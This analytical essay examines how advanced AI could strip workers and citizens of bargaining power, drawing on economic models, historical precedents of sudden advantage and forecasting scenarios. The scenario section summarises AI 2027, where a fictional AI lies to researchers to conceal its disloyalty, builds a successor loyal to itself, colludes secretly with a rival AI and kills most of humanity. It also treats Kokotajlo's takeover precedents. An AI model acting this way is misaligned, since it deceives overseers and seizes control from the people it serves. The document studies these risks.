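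Drago and Laine expect humans to keep control of the powerful organisations, at least for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems might end up making most of the decisions, in which case the owners would lose control too. Giving everyone a share in the owners' wealth would help if humans kept control, but might achieve little if AI systems made most of the decisions.

Neither account shows that governments would abandon people as soon as they became unproductive. Governments already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners vote, many have children who work, and today's workers expect to be old one day. Of these three sources of support, only the vote would remain under full automation. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist incentives for a long time, but they think incentives usually prevail. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic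 Risks of AI*, treats the breakdown of democratic institutions under AGI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but severe outcome, and thinks AI might also create great abundance and freedom.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists commonly argue that a person can be worth employing even if a machine is better at everything, because the machine's time is limited.

Suppose a machine can write 100 reports or cook 20 meals in an hour, and a person can write 1 report or cook 2 meals. The machine gives up 5 reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only half a report. If the person spends an hour cooking 2 meals, the machine saves 6 minutes and can write 10 more reports. The person has a comparative advantage in cooking and so has a job, even though the machine cooks ten times as fast.

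If a machine can do in six minutes what a person does in an hour, nobody would pay the person more for that hour than six minutes of the machine's rent. If the machine rents for $200 an hour, the person can earn at most $20 an hour. If the rent falls to $20, that maximum falls to $2. Someone who needs $5 an hour for food and housing could not live on their wages once the rent fell below $50. In general, wages fall below subsistence when a machine can do an hour of a person's best-paid work for less than the person needs to earn per hour to live. Cheap machines might also make necessities cheaper, so the outcome depends on whether the cost of the machine or the cost of living falls faster.

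The essay *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues from comparative advantage that human labour will keep its value, comparing AI to a skilled professional who could do factory work but earns more by teaching at a university. A commenter objected that if robots cost a twentieth as much as workers, any company that kept its workers would go out of business. The commenter added that building 100 million humanoid robots a year would already disrupt the demand for labour, and the world now makes about 90 million cars a year. Comparative advantage keeps wages up only while machines stay scarce, and the commenter's objection is that they might become plentiful.

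Comparative advantage does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. Horses are an example. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep them, mostly for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

People have fared better than horses under past automation. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* notes that new human tasks seem to have appeared faster than machines replaced old ones. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, accepts that wages and living standards have risen through two centuries of automation, but argues that AGI could end this trend because it could replace workers in every task, including any new ones.

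Drago and Laine summarise three ways Barnett thinks wages could fall, beginning with a sudden shortage of equipment. Suppose 100 workers share 100 tools, output is the square root of workers times tools, and each worker earns what one more worker would add to output. Output is 100, and each worker earns 0.5. If 9,900 AI workers who can do the same jobs join them, output rises to 1,000, but each worker, human or AI, earns only 0.05. The tool owners' income rises from 50 to 500.

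Wages would return to 0.5 if somebody built another 9,900 tools. Barnett's second mechanism involves inputs that nobody can build more of, such as land. If the 100 tools were 100 fields, wages would stay low, and the landowners would keep most of the gain. His third mechanism is that people need food and AI does not. Companies would keep adding AI workers as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, even after the wage had fallen below what a human needs to survive.

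### What growth models say about wages and labour's share

In some economic models, wages are higher after AGI but workers have almost no leverage. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which computers can do all valuable work, including physical work through robots, and computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must increase for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing food and energy or maintaining security, while supplementary work might include the arts, hospitality and even judging court cases.

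Restrepo shows that machines eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of this work for people. Suppose machines produced all the energy and only people delivered food. Energy production could grow a thousandfold while deliveries hardly grew, and the shortage of deliveries would hold back the rest of the economy. Using some computing power for deliveries would then increase total output.

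If all work is bottleneck work, total output in the long run is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. People earn A × H in total, so their share of income is H / (Q + H). If H is 100, they receive half of all income when Q is also 100, but only 1% when Q has grown to 9,900. Their total income is 100A in both cases, so they become no poorer while the owners of computing power become much richer.

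Restrepo cites estimates that the human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. At the higher figure, the brains of 8 billion people together perform nearly 10²⁸, far more than the 10²¹ he gives for all of today's computers. He also cites an estimate that computing power could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, and at that level labour's share of income would be practically zero.

In this model, people may keep doing some supplementary work. Fortune (2026) reported this as a prediction that AGI will not replace most human work because the work is not important enough, but in his paper Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility". Keeping this work would not protect people's wages. Companies would leave it to them because so many workers were available that wages had fallen below the cost of the computing power needed to replace them.

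Restrepo nevertheless finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. If they earned less, some of them could set up a zone without AGI, work there as they do today, and earn their old wages. This argument assumes that the zone would need nothing scarce. If it needed land, its members would have to outbid companies that wanted it for data centres.

He answers first that AGI would help to increase the supply of land and energy, and second that even if it did not, people's combined income from wages and land would still rise. The example with 100 fields shows why the second answer would not reassure a worker without land. The human workers' total pay falls from 50 to 5 while the landowners' income rises from 50 to 500, so combined income rises even though the workers lose nine-tenths of their pay.

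Wages might also rise for years before they fell. While a few essential tasks still need people, those people are scarce and can demand high pay. Drago and Laine cite modelling by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse as machines take over the last tasks. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified version in which wages grow and then collapse before automation is complete. Early wage growth would therefore be poor evidence that workers were safe. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, automation advances quickly and then stalls, and wages fall sharply but later recover.

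Restrepo describes two paths to full automation. If computing power is the main constraint, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise throughout. If the algorithms are the constraint, a company can automate a task everywhere as soon as it discovers how, and the people who did it may lose much of their income at once. The first path would give workers more time to bargain while employers still needed them.

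Even if wages stayed high, strikes would lose their force. In the example above, a strike by every human worker would cut output by half when Q is 100 but by only 1% when Q is 9,900. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed". His model also assumes competitive markets that pay everyone for what they contribute. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* calls most economic modelling of this period irrelevant or misleading because it keeps the structure of today's economy and changes only a few numbers. This is a strong objection when the models are applied to negotiating power, because they assume that somebody enforces the contracts.

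### Work that people want done by people

People might still pay for a human performance, a human priest or a game of football between human teams. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), Alex Imas, Google DeepMind's director of AGI economics, and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, discuss this "relational sector" as something that could stay scarce when machines can make almost everything else.

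Restrepo doubts that this preference would always hold. A patient may prefer a human therapist to a mediocre machine, but Restrepo asks whether the patient would still do so if the machine matched the world's best therapists, knew the patient perfectly and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse a sick child the best medical care because it lacked a human touch. His argument is stronger for medicine than for a wedding or a football match, where customers are partly paying for the presence of people.

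The customers must also have money. If a singer and a chef pay each other for their services, both may live better, but neither can pay the electricity company unless one of them sells something to someone with other income. Those buyers would often be the owners of machines, land and computing power. If there were few owners and billions of people offering to sing for them, only the most popular singers would earn much.

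The owners of factories and power stations could also easily endure a strike in this sector. They would miss concerts, but their facilities would keep running. Jobs in the sector could support many people and give their lives purpose without giving them much influence over laws or taxes.

### Property as a substitute for work

Someone who owned part of the automated economy would not need a wage. If shares grew tenfold along with the economy, a person with $50,000 in shares would have $500,000, but a person with no savings would gain nothing from the rise. Much of the gain might also go to private or new companies whose shares the public could not buy. Restrepo suggests either taxing the gains to pay everyone an income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns.

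Property can provide income without providing power. An investor who owns a millionth of an AI company receives a millionth of its dividends but cannot block any of its decisions. A whole population of small shareholders would gain some control only if they agreed on a demand and replaced the directors.

Ownership is also easier to take away than a skill. Someone who forces a surgeon to operate still depends on her, and she can refuse or do it badly. To take her shares, a government only has to change the register of owners. She keeps them because courts would rule against the seizure and police would enforce the ruling. If machines replaced the police, her ownership would depend on whom those machines obeyed.

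In the discussion of *On owning galaxies*, one commenter argues that the survival of property rights is one of several possible outcomes. If AI were misaligned, nobody would get anything. If it served humanity's interests, it might redistribute all wealth, but the commenter does not think developers are working towards that. Instead, the commenter expects AI to keep following its developer's written rules as the developer intended. Those rules might well respect existing property, in which case shareholders everywhere would rely on a document written by one company.

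A government could also end people's ownership without breaking any rule, by taxing land according to what its most productive user could earn from it. If a data centre could earn a hundred times as much as a block of flats, the residents might have to sell because they could not afford the tax. They would receive the market price, but when they looked for a new home, data centres could outbid them for that land too.

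### Votes and constitutions

AI could make a constitution harder to break. A general can bribe soldiers or threaten their families, but neither would work on machines that refused every unlawful order. If AI systems ran the army and the tax office and obeyed the law, citizens could keep their rights without being productive or posing a threat. Their votes would then give them much of the bargaining power that their work gives them now.

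The same reliability would suit a dictator. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments will find AI officials attractive because such officials would not take bribes, build their own power or challenge authority out of personal conviction. The protection therefore depends on who can change the machines' instructions. Other states would face the same difficulty in trusting an American promise not to attack them.

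Drago and Laine think people probably need democracy to keep their position. An autocrat may build a welfare state because he fears a revolt, but he can withdraw it once surveillance and autonomous weapons remove that danger. Voters in a democracy could demand legal limits on AI armies, or a share in computing power, while their government still needs soldiers and taxpayers. Those rights would then have to survive later governments that no longer needed the voters' consent.

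### AI agents that bargain for individuals

Drago and Laine also want AI that serves individual users. In the short term, they favour systems that make workers more useful over systems that replace them. In the long term, they want to align AI directly to each user, so that everyone has some control in the AI economy.

An agent of this kind could help people get more out of the power they already have. It could read every clause of a lease, compare thousands of landlords, and find other tenants who want the same change. If 10,000 tenants threatened to leave together, a landlord might concede something that no single tenant could get.

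But an agent cannot create an outside option. A brilliant negotiator might get the workers in the first section's example slightly more than half of the small surplus that remained, but could not restore their old wages. If the agent could earn money, for example by designing products for other customers, its user would have a new source of income. That income would come from owning the agent and the computing power it ran on.

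The user would also need to keep control of the agent. If it ran on a rented service, the provider could raise the price, weaken the agent or cut off access during a dispute. A large company could also afford far more computing power in a negotiation. Drago and Laine expect AI to start replacing workers before new tools for coordination are ready, so tenants and workers might get such agents only after they had lost much of their bargaining power.

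### Many AI systems and people who own none

Drago and Laine expect AI to develop too gradually for one company or country to win outright, but they do not think competition among several powers would solve the problem. Two AI companies would compete on price for a customer with money, but neither would have a commercial reason to offer anything to a person without any.

They use "anarchy as architect", a theory by McInnes and colleagues, to explain why competition between governments could make matters worse. Governments must choose institutions that let them keep up with their rivals, even if other institutions would be better for their people. In the industrial age, educated and prosperous citizens made a state stronger. If that stopped being true, a state that taxed its AI companies to support everyone might grow more slowly than one that spent the money on more machines.

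A country that supports its citizens would grow more slowly than one that reinvests everything, by an amount that depends on how much it spends. Suppose two countries would each grow by 50% a year if they reinvested everything, but one spends a fifth of its output on its citizens. It grows by 40% instead, and after ten years it is about half as large as the other. If it spends only 1%, it ends up about 3% smaller, and by then its citizens receive more each year than half of what the whole country produced at the start. A rich country could therefore support its people at little risk to its position, provided they did not need large amounts of something scarce, such as land or energy. Whether it would do so is a political question, which people who owned nothing could influence only by voting.

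Those votes might also have less effect if AI companies could choose between countries. A government that wanted to tax them more heavily would risk losing their next data centres to other countries. A tax that several governments agreed on would be harder to avoid, but any government outside the agreement could gain by offering lower rates. Its citizens might see little of that gain, because it would be attracting the companies by promising to tax them less.

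## Historical cases of sudden advantage and lost leverage

Economic models can show how far ahead a country or company might get, but not whether it would use its lead to dominate others or whether rulers would keep sharing power with people they no longer needed. History offers some evidence on both questions, though every case differs from superintelligence in important ways.

### The American nuclear monopoly

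From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it did not use them to disarm or conquer the Soviet Union, its main rival. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* dates the end of the monopoly to the first Soviet test, in 1949. People who expect states to survive a rival's technological lead can cite this as a case in which the leader held back.

The United States had few bombs during its nuclear monopoly, which limited its advantage. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 6 bombs in 1945, 11 in 1946, 32 in 1947, 110 in 1948 and 235 in 1949. The early figures may overstate the usable arsenal. When the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman in April 1947, the United States probably had parts for about seven bombs, none fully assembled. In September 1945, military planners had estimated that the country needed at least 123 bombs,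 and ideally 466. By Gartner's count, the arsenal passed the lower number only in 1949, the last year of the monopoly.

More bombs might not have been enough either. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 bombs. The committee expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%, but not to force a surrender. The Soviet army could still have advanced into Western Europe.

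Some people wanted the United States to act before its nuclear monopoly ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity of any country outside its alliances to make atomic weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Russell mostly argued for threatening war unless Moscow accepted international control of atomic energy, though he was willing to carry out the threat.

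In June 1946, the US government opened negotiations on the Baruch Plan, which would have placed the world's atomic resources, including the American arsenal, under an international authority. The talks deadlocked over Soviet objections to verification, because Moscow would have had to admit inspectors while Washington still had its bombs. Any country that a leader in AI asked to stop first would be in the same position.

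In April 1950, NSC-68, a review of American strategy, rejected preventive war on the grounds that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and that atomic bombing alone would probably not make the Soviet government surrender. Officials had felt less urgency than they should have, because in mid-1949 the CIA still considered 1953 the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb.

Few people at the time could judge how strong the American position was. Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes a 1949 speech by Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control. He complained that hardly anyone outside the Atomic Energy Commission and the senior military knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. The government first released figures for those years in 1993, according to Federation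 of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Legislators overseeing a secret AI project could know just as little about what their own government was able to do.

A later episode is better evidence of restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The American arsenal was nearing its 1967 peak of 31,255 warheads, so a shortage of bombs was no obstacle, yet the United States let China test a bomb in 1964. But the Soviet Union could by then retaliate against the United States, so the Americans still had something to fear when they held back.

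In both cases the leading state would have had to kill a great many people for an uncertain result. Forethought speculates that a state with superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals without bloodshed, in which case neither of the reasons for restraint given in NSC-68 would apply. AI that does research might also widen its owner's lead every month, whereas having atomic bombs did not speed up the design of better ones.

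### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the Spanish conquests of the Americas, tiny forces brought down large empires within a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that if only one country had superintelligence, the others might be as helpless against it as the Aztecs were against the Spaniards. But Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, thinks the conquerors' technology was only moderately better than their opponents', so an AI might take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined.

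Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses by Kokotajlo's count, or 600 men, 16 horses and ten cannon according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. He took the emperor hostage and lost control of the capital, Tenochtitlán, but captured it in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He seized the emperor Atahualpa in an ambush although an army of some 40,000 stood nearby, then collected a huge ransom and executed him. In the Indian Ocean, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and in several battles his enemies had more cannon, but he captured several ports that controlled much of the region's trade.

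Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, guesses that the invaders' experience was decisive. The Portuguese had been taking African ports for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The Aztecs and Incas had never met such invaders and misjudged what the Spanish would dare to do.

Local allies did most of the fighting in Mexico. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the final assault on Tenochtitlán involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions within the empires among the causes historians emphasise, along with Spanish boldness, firepower and horses. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and imposed their rule on their allies too. The city of Tlaxcala, their most important ally, kept some privileges, but its negotiating power had been greatest before Tenochtitlán fell. A middle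 power that helped one AI leader defeat another would run the same risk.

The main dispute is over disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives smallpox as much credit for the fall of Tenochtitlán as Spanish arms and strategy. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the city after Cortés had held the emperor captive and fled, and killed his allies as well. He adds that disease played no part in Afonso's victories. He also argues that even if disease cut the defenders' strength by 90%, a force that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. One critic answered that a society that loses nine-tenths of its people loses far more than nine-tenths of its strength, because its chain of command collapses. Kokotajlo briefly limited his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading more history.

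Kokotajlo is less convincing when he denies having picked only successes. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Afonso failed to take Aden, the port near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513. A Chinese fleet defeated the Portuguese at Tunmen in 1521, the year Tenochtitlán fell. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes win quickly, but Kokotajlo does not count the attempts, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

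Defenders could also learn. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet emperor, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements but could not retake his capital. Japan had far more warning when Western warships arrived in the 1850s, and it modernised its army and industry without losing its independence. Governments today know that rivals are trying to build superintelligence and can study its weaker predecessors, so they are closer to Japan's position than to Atahualpa's. They would lose this advantage if the leading system improved faster than anyone could study it.

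### The English East India Company

Cortés fought in the name of a king, but the English East India Company, which later conquered much of India, was a private business. It is the best historical support for the idea that a business can overpower governments, although its home government slowly regained control over it.

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. A charter of 1661 let it make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. It built fortified trading posts at Madras and Calcutta and took over Bombay from the Crown in 1668. It hired soldiers, most of them Indian, to guard its warehouses against European rivals.

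The East India Company won its first large territory through a conspiracy. In 1757 Robert Clive led about 3,000 troops against the ruler of Bengal, who had around 50,000, at the Battle of Plassey. Clive had secretly agreed to make the Bengali commander Mir Jafar the new ruler, and Mir Jafar's troops stood aside during the battle. The company gained about £2.5 million and Clive £234,000. The company won again at Buxar in 1764, and the next year the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and neighbouring provinces. Indian taxpayers then paid for the army that conquered more of India. By the early nineteenth century the company had something like 200,000 soldiers.

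A financial crisis in 1772 forced the East India Company to ask for a government loan. In return, Parliament passed the Regulating Act of 1773, which imposed a governor-general and a supreme court. In 1783 the company lobbied against a bill that would have put its affairs under commissioners chosen by Parliament. King George III pressed the House of Lords to reject the bill and then dismissed the ministers who had proposed it. But the next government passed the India Act of 1784, which gave a government board control over the company's political decisions.

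Parliament ended most of the East India Company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and its remaining trading business in 1833. In 1857 many of its Indian soldiers rebelled, and the following year Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. The company dissolved in 1874.

Britain's government had more power over the East India Company than India's rulers did. The company depended on the government to renew its charter every twenty years, lend it money in a crisis and protect it with the Royal Navy. Its directors also lived in London, where officials could arrest them. Bengal's ruler had none of this leverage. This supports the earlier distinction between an AI developer's power over its own government and its power over a foreign one.

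However, the East India Company never had better weapons than the British state, and its armies were months away from Britain by sea. A developer with superintelligence might be stronger than its home government, and that government's offices might be using its systems. Parliament also had 101 years between the Battle of Plassey and the transfer of the company's rule to the Crown, while Cotra's argument concerns a lead of months.

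### Oil income and democracy

India's taxpayers had no vote, but rulers in other countries have had to bargain with taxpayers. Oil revenue provides a partial test of what happens when a government has another source of money, and the idea of an "intelligence curse" is based on an analogy with oil.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, studied 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's fuel exports, as a share of its economy, with its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy scale, controlling for income, religion, OECD membership and its initial democracy score. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 by about 1.5 points. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports, which employ many more people and bring the state less money, did not.

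Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can tax people less and spend more on keeping them content; they can pay for larger security forces; or oil wealth may not produce the education and specialised jobs that help people organise.

Much of the result depended on comparing different countries. When Ross controlled for anything peculiar to the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it was still statistically significant. In a footnote, he reported a stricter test using fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time to remove permanent differences such as geography. Oil was no longer significant in that test.

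Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this stricter approach in their 2011 challenge. They collected data from 1800 to 2006, with 163 countries in their main model, and found no evidence that oil income reduced democracy. They also charted 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, only 8 seemed to become less democratic, while 19 seemed to become more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

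*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) used the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil income became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it.

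They also objected to the 53 charts. Most of the world became more democratic after the 1970s, so an oil state that became slightly more democratic may still have made less progress than it would have without oil. To detect that, researchers need to compare it with countries that had no oil.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Using fixed effects and assuming that oil's influence changed in 1980, Andersen and Ross estimate that an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If they assume it changed in 1984, the estimated drop is 4.7 points. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change.

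Later work has narrowed the claim. In his review *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), Ross finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, which is a different claim from saying that it destroys democracies. Even this narrower finding has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it.

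Oil wealth appears to harm democracy less in rich countries, which is mildly reassuring for rich democracies with AI developers. Ross's original model predicts that a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points on his ten-point democracy scale if average income were $800, but by only 0.16 if it were $8,000. Norway remained democratic after finding oil, but its government still needed nurses, engineers and soldiers. Full automation could remove that need along with the need for taxpayers.

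The results also suggest that who receives the income matters as much as how large it is. Oil had no clear effect on democracy when most of the profit went to foreign companies. If private developers kept most of the income from AI, a government might still have to bargain for its revenue, but with those companies instead of its citizens.

### Why elites extended the vote

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), ask why rich people who controlled a government would let poorer people vote and tax them. They argue that the rich feared revolution and needed to make a promise that would still hold after the fear had passed.

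Suppose a successful revolution would be worth 4 a year to the poor, after allowing for the damage. In a year of unrest, the rich can prevent a revolution by giving the poor 10, but in quiet years they have no reason to pay anything. If unrest comes one year in five, these payments average only 2 a year, so poor people who care about the long run would do better to revolt while they can. They would not revolt if the right to vote reliably brought them 5 a year, and the rich would grant it to avoid losing everything.

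If unrest came every other year, the payments would average 5, and the rich could keep the peace without sharing power. In the theory, elites therefore extend the vote when the threat of revolt is serious but temporary. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with its strong and permanent socialist movement, introduced welfare programmes before it had full democracy.

Britain is their main example. The Reform Act of 1832 increased the electorate from about 500,000 to 800,000 after riots and mass protests, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, said he wanted reform to prevent revolution. Further acts followed in 1867 and 1884. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) tested the argument by mapping the rural "Swing riots" of 1830–31 around 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with riots within ten kilometres were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831.

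Other scholars think elites had their own reasons for extending the vote. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that a majority of existing voters could gain from a wider electorate, because politicians would then have to win support with public services such as clean water instead of favours for a few. Historians of the 1867 act stress party rivalry, since the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli accepted a much broader electorate partly to outmanoeuvre the Liberals. Ben Ansell and David Samuels (2014) emphasise newly rich groups who wanted protection against the state more than redistribution to the poor. Fear of revolution also does little to explain why New Zealand let women vote in 1893.

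The disagreement matters for people whose work and obedience are no longer needed. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, rulers with machine police would never again have to offer the vote, and people who already had it could no longer threaten to revolt if they lost it. If the critics are right, competition among the powerful might keep elections going for longer, because each faction could still gain from winning votes, though only while the losing factions accepted the count.

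### Leads, intentions and dependence

How long one side holds a lead does not predict how much it will gain. Cortés took Tenochtitlán in about two years, but the Soviet Union was still independent and armed after the United States had held a nuclear monopoly for four. Cortés captured the Aztec ruler and then the capital, while the United States built up weapons that could destroy cities but were no use for governing them.

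The people formally in charge did not always decide whether to use an advantage. Cortés invaded Mexico against the orders of his superiors, and the East India Company's directors in London often learned of wars after their officers in India had started them. American presidents kept much tighter control of the atomic bomb. A promise not to dominate others is therefore more reliable if the company or government making it can control its own staff and AI systems.

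All of these rulers needed other people. The East India Company's rule depended on Indian soldiers, and it did not survive their rebellion. The small oil monarchies of the Persian Gulf come closest to a state that needs little from its citizens. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their once-powerful merchants. Citizens of both countries have since lived well, but with much less political power than wealth. Most residents are foreign workers. They cannot vote and get little of the oil money, and employers can replace them with workers from elsewhere.

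## Scenarios, exercises and probability estimates

No past ruler had machines that could do research, run factories and fight without people, so forecasters who want to picture such a ruler have to invent scenarios. The best known is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read it, including American vice president JD Vance.

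### What a scenario can show

Kokotajlo's team wrote *AI 2027* forwards from the present, repeatedly asking what would happen next. They explain in the scenario that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending.

Writing a detailed scenario means filling in steps that an abstract argument can skip. Kokotajlo's team, for example, had to decide who at the leading project would refuse to slow down, and why. In their story, researchers at OpenBrain, an invented American company, discover that their AI has lied to them about research that might have exposed its disloyalty. The discovery leaks and causes an outcry, and OpenBrain must either carry on or go back to a less capable model. The evidence against the AI is frightening but speculative, and China is only a few months behind. The company leaders and defence officials who make the decision would also lose a lot of power if they slowed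 down. Even if nothing else in the story comes true, any plan that relies on the leading project to stop voluntarily has to deal with this conflict of interest.

A scenario cannot show how likely its ending is. If a story has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has only about a 35% chance. The ending may still be more likely than that, because other sequences can lead to it. For example, a different company might build the disloyal AI, or nobody might ever catch it lying. Refuting one step of *AI 2027* therefore does not show that its endings are improbable.

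Kokotajlo's team say they tried to predict events accurately in *AI 2027*, and they do not recommend what they depict. They said they were unsure about the timing, and thought the events of 2027 might happen up to five times more slowly or more quickly. Other writers use stories only as illustrations. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar tells a story, labelled hypothetical, about a company called Apex AI and a "Project Fortress" to show how a few people might take control.

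### Who holds power at the end

In the race ending, one of two in *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain keeps using its most capable model, which is not available to the public. The model designs a successor that is loyal to it rather than to people. American officials give the successor more and more authority, partly because its advice is so good and partly because China has a similar system. The two AIs secretly make a deal and persuade both governments to accept it as a peace treaty. They build robots until they no longer need human workers, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. Both governments keep their armies, laws and territory until shortly before the attack, even though they can no longer refuse anything the AIs want.

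In the slowdown ending, a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. The committee brings in outside safety researchers and gives OpenBrain the computing power of its American competitors. OpenBrain eventually builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee. China's superintelligence is weaker and secretly disloyal to its own government, so it agrees to cooperate in return for resources in distant space. A few years later, protests in China turn into a bloodless coup planned by the AIs, and elections follow. Other countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is under American control.

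In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, people have a basic income and cures for many diseases, and poverty disappears even in developing countries. But almost all government revenue comes from AI companies, so a taxpayers' revolt or a general strike would achieve very little. Even the richest investors have less power than the few people who control the AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe this ending as an irreversible concentration of power, and the other ending as human extinction.

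*AI 2027* explains in a footnote that the slowdown ending was harder to write because, unlike the first ending, it was meant to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. The slowdown ending is therefore better evidence of what would have to go right than of what would probably happen. In it, the committee has to vote to slow down, the researchers have to solve alignment within months, and the committee members then have to share the benefits with people who cannot make them do so.

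*Situational Awareness*, an essay series published in June 2024 by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, describes a different path. Aschenbrenner, who expected superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, predicted AGI by about 2027 and a US government project to build superintelligence soon afterwards. The leading companies would join the project and their researchers would move to secure sites. He expected the president and the military chain of command to have the final say, because he considered it unacceptable for a company's chief executive to control such a weapon.

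Aschenbrenner wanted close allies to take part in the project. A wider group of countries would agree not to build superintelligence in return for some of the benefits and a promise that the United States would not use it against them. He also hoped to offer China a deal once the American lead was clear. Foreign governments would keep their sovereignty under this plan as long as the United States honoured its promises. American citizens would rely on their constitution, which he pointed out had survived more than two centuries of technological change. He wrote little about what citizens could still withhold if machines did the work of soldiers and officials.

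In all of these endings, a middle power cannot refuse the leader, and ordinary people cannot stop anything by refusing to work. What happens to them depends on whom the strongest AI obeys, which the writers chose. The stories are also not independent. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both worked at OpenAI, and both assume an intelligence explosion fast enough to make a short lead decisive. Their agreement that a single project would dominate therefore adds little to the arguments for that assumption.

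Kokotajlo's team has since written *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what it thinks should happen instead. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a cautious decade in which people solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen, one of the team, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Several companies in several countries would move forward together, so other governments would still have more than one supplier. The story describes a route to shared power that the team recommends but does not forecast.

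### Could everyone else defend themselves?

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published a reply to *AI 2027*. He took the danger seriously and supported slowing AI development, but he objected that in the race ending, one AI becomes almost all-powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argued that the scenario's world, which by 2030 has cured many diseases and built enormous numbers of robots, could also have fitted its buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new pathogens. He expected AI to help defenders secure their software, and thought people could use AI running on their own devices to protect themselves from manipulation.

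If he is right, several governments could survive a rival with better AI, because they would only need to make an attack fail. The argument for helping one trustworthy project win the race would also be much weaker. Buterin was particularly worried about the common assumption that building a single well-behaved AI hegemon is the only way forward.

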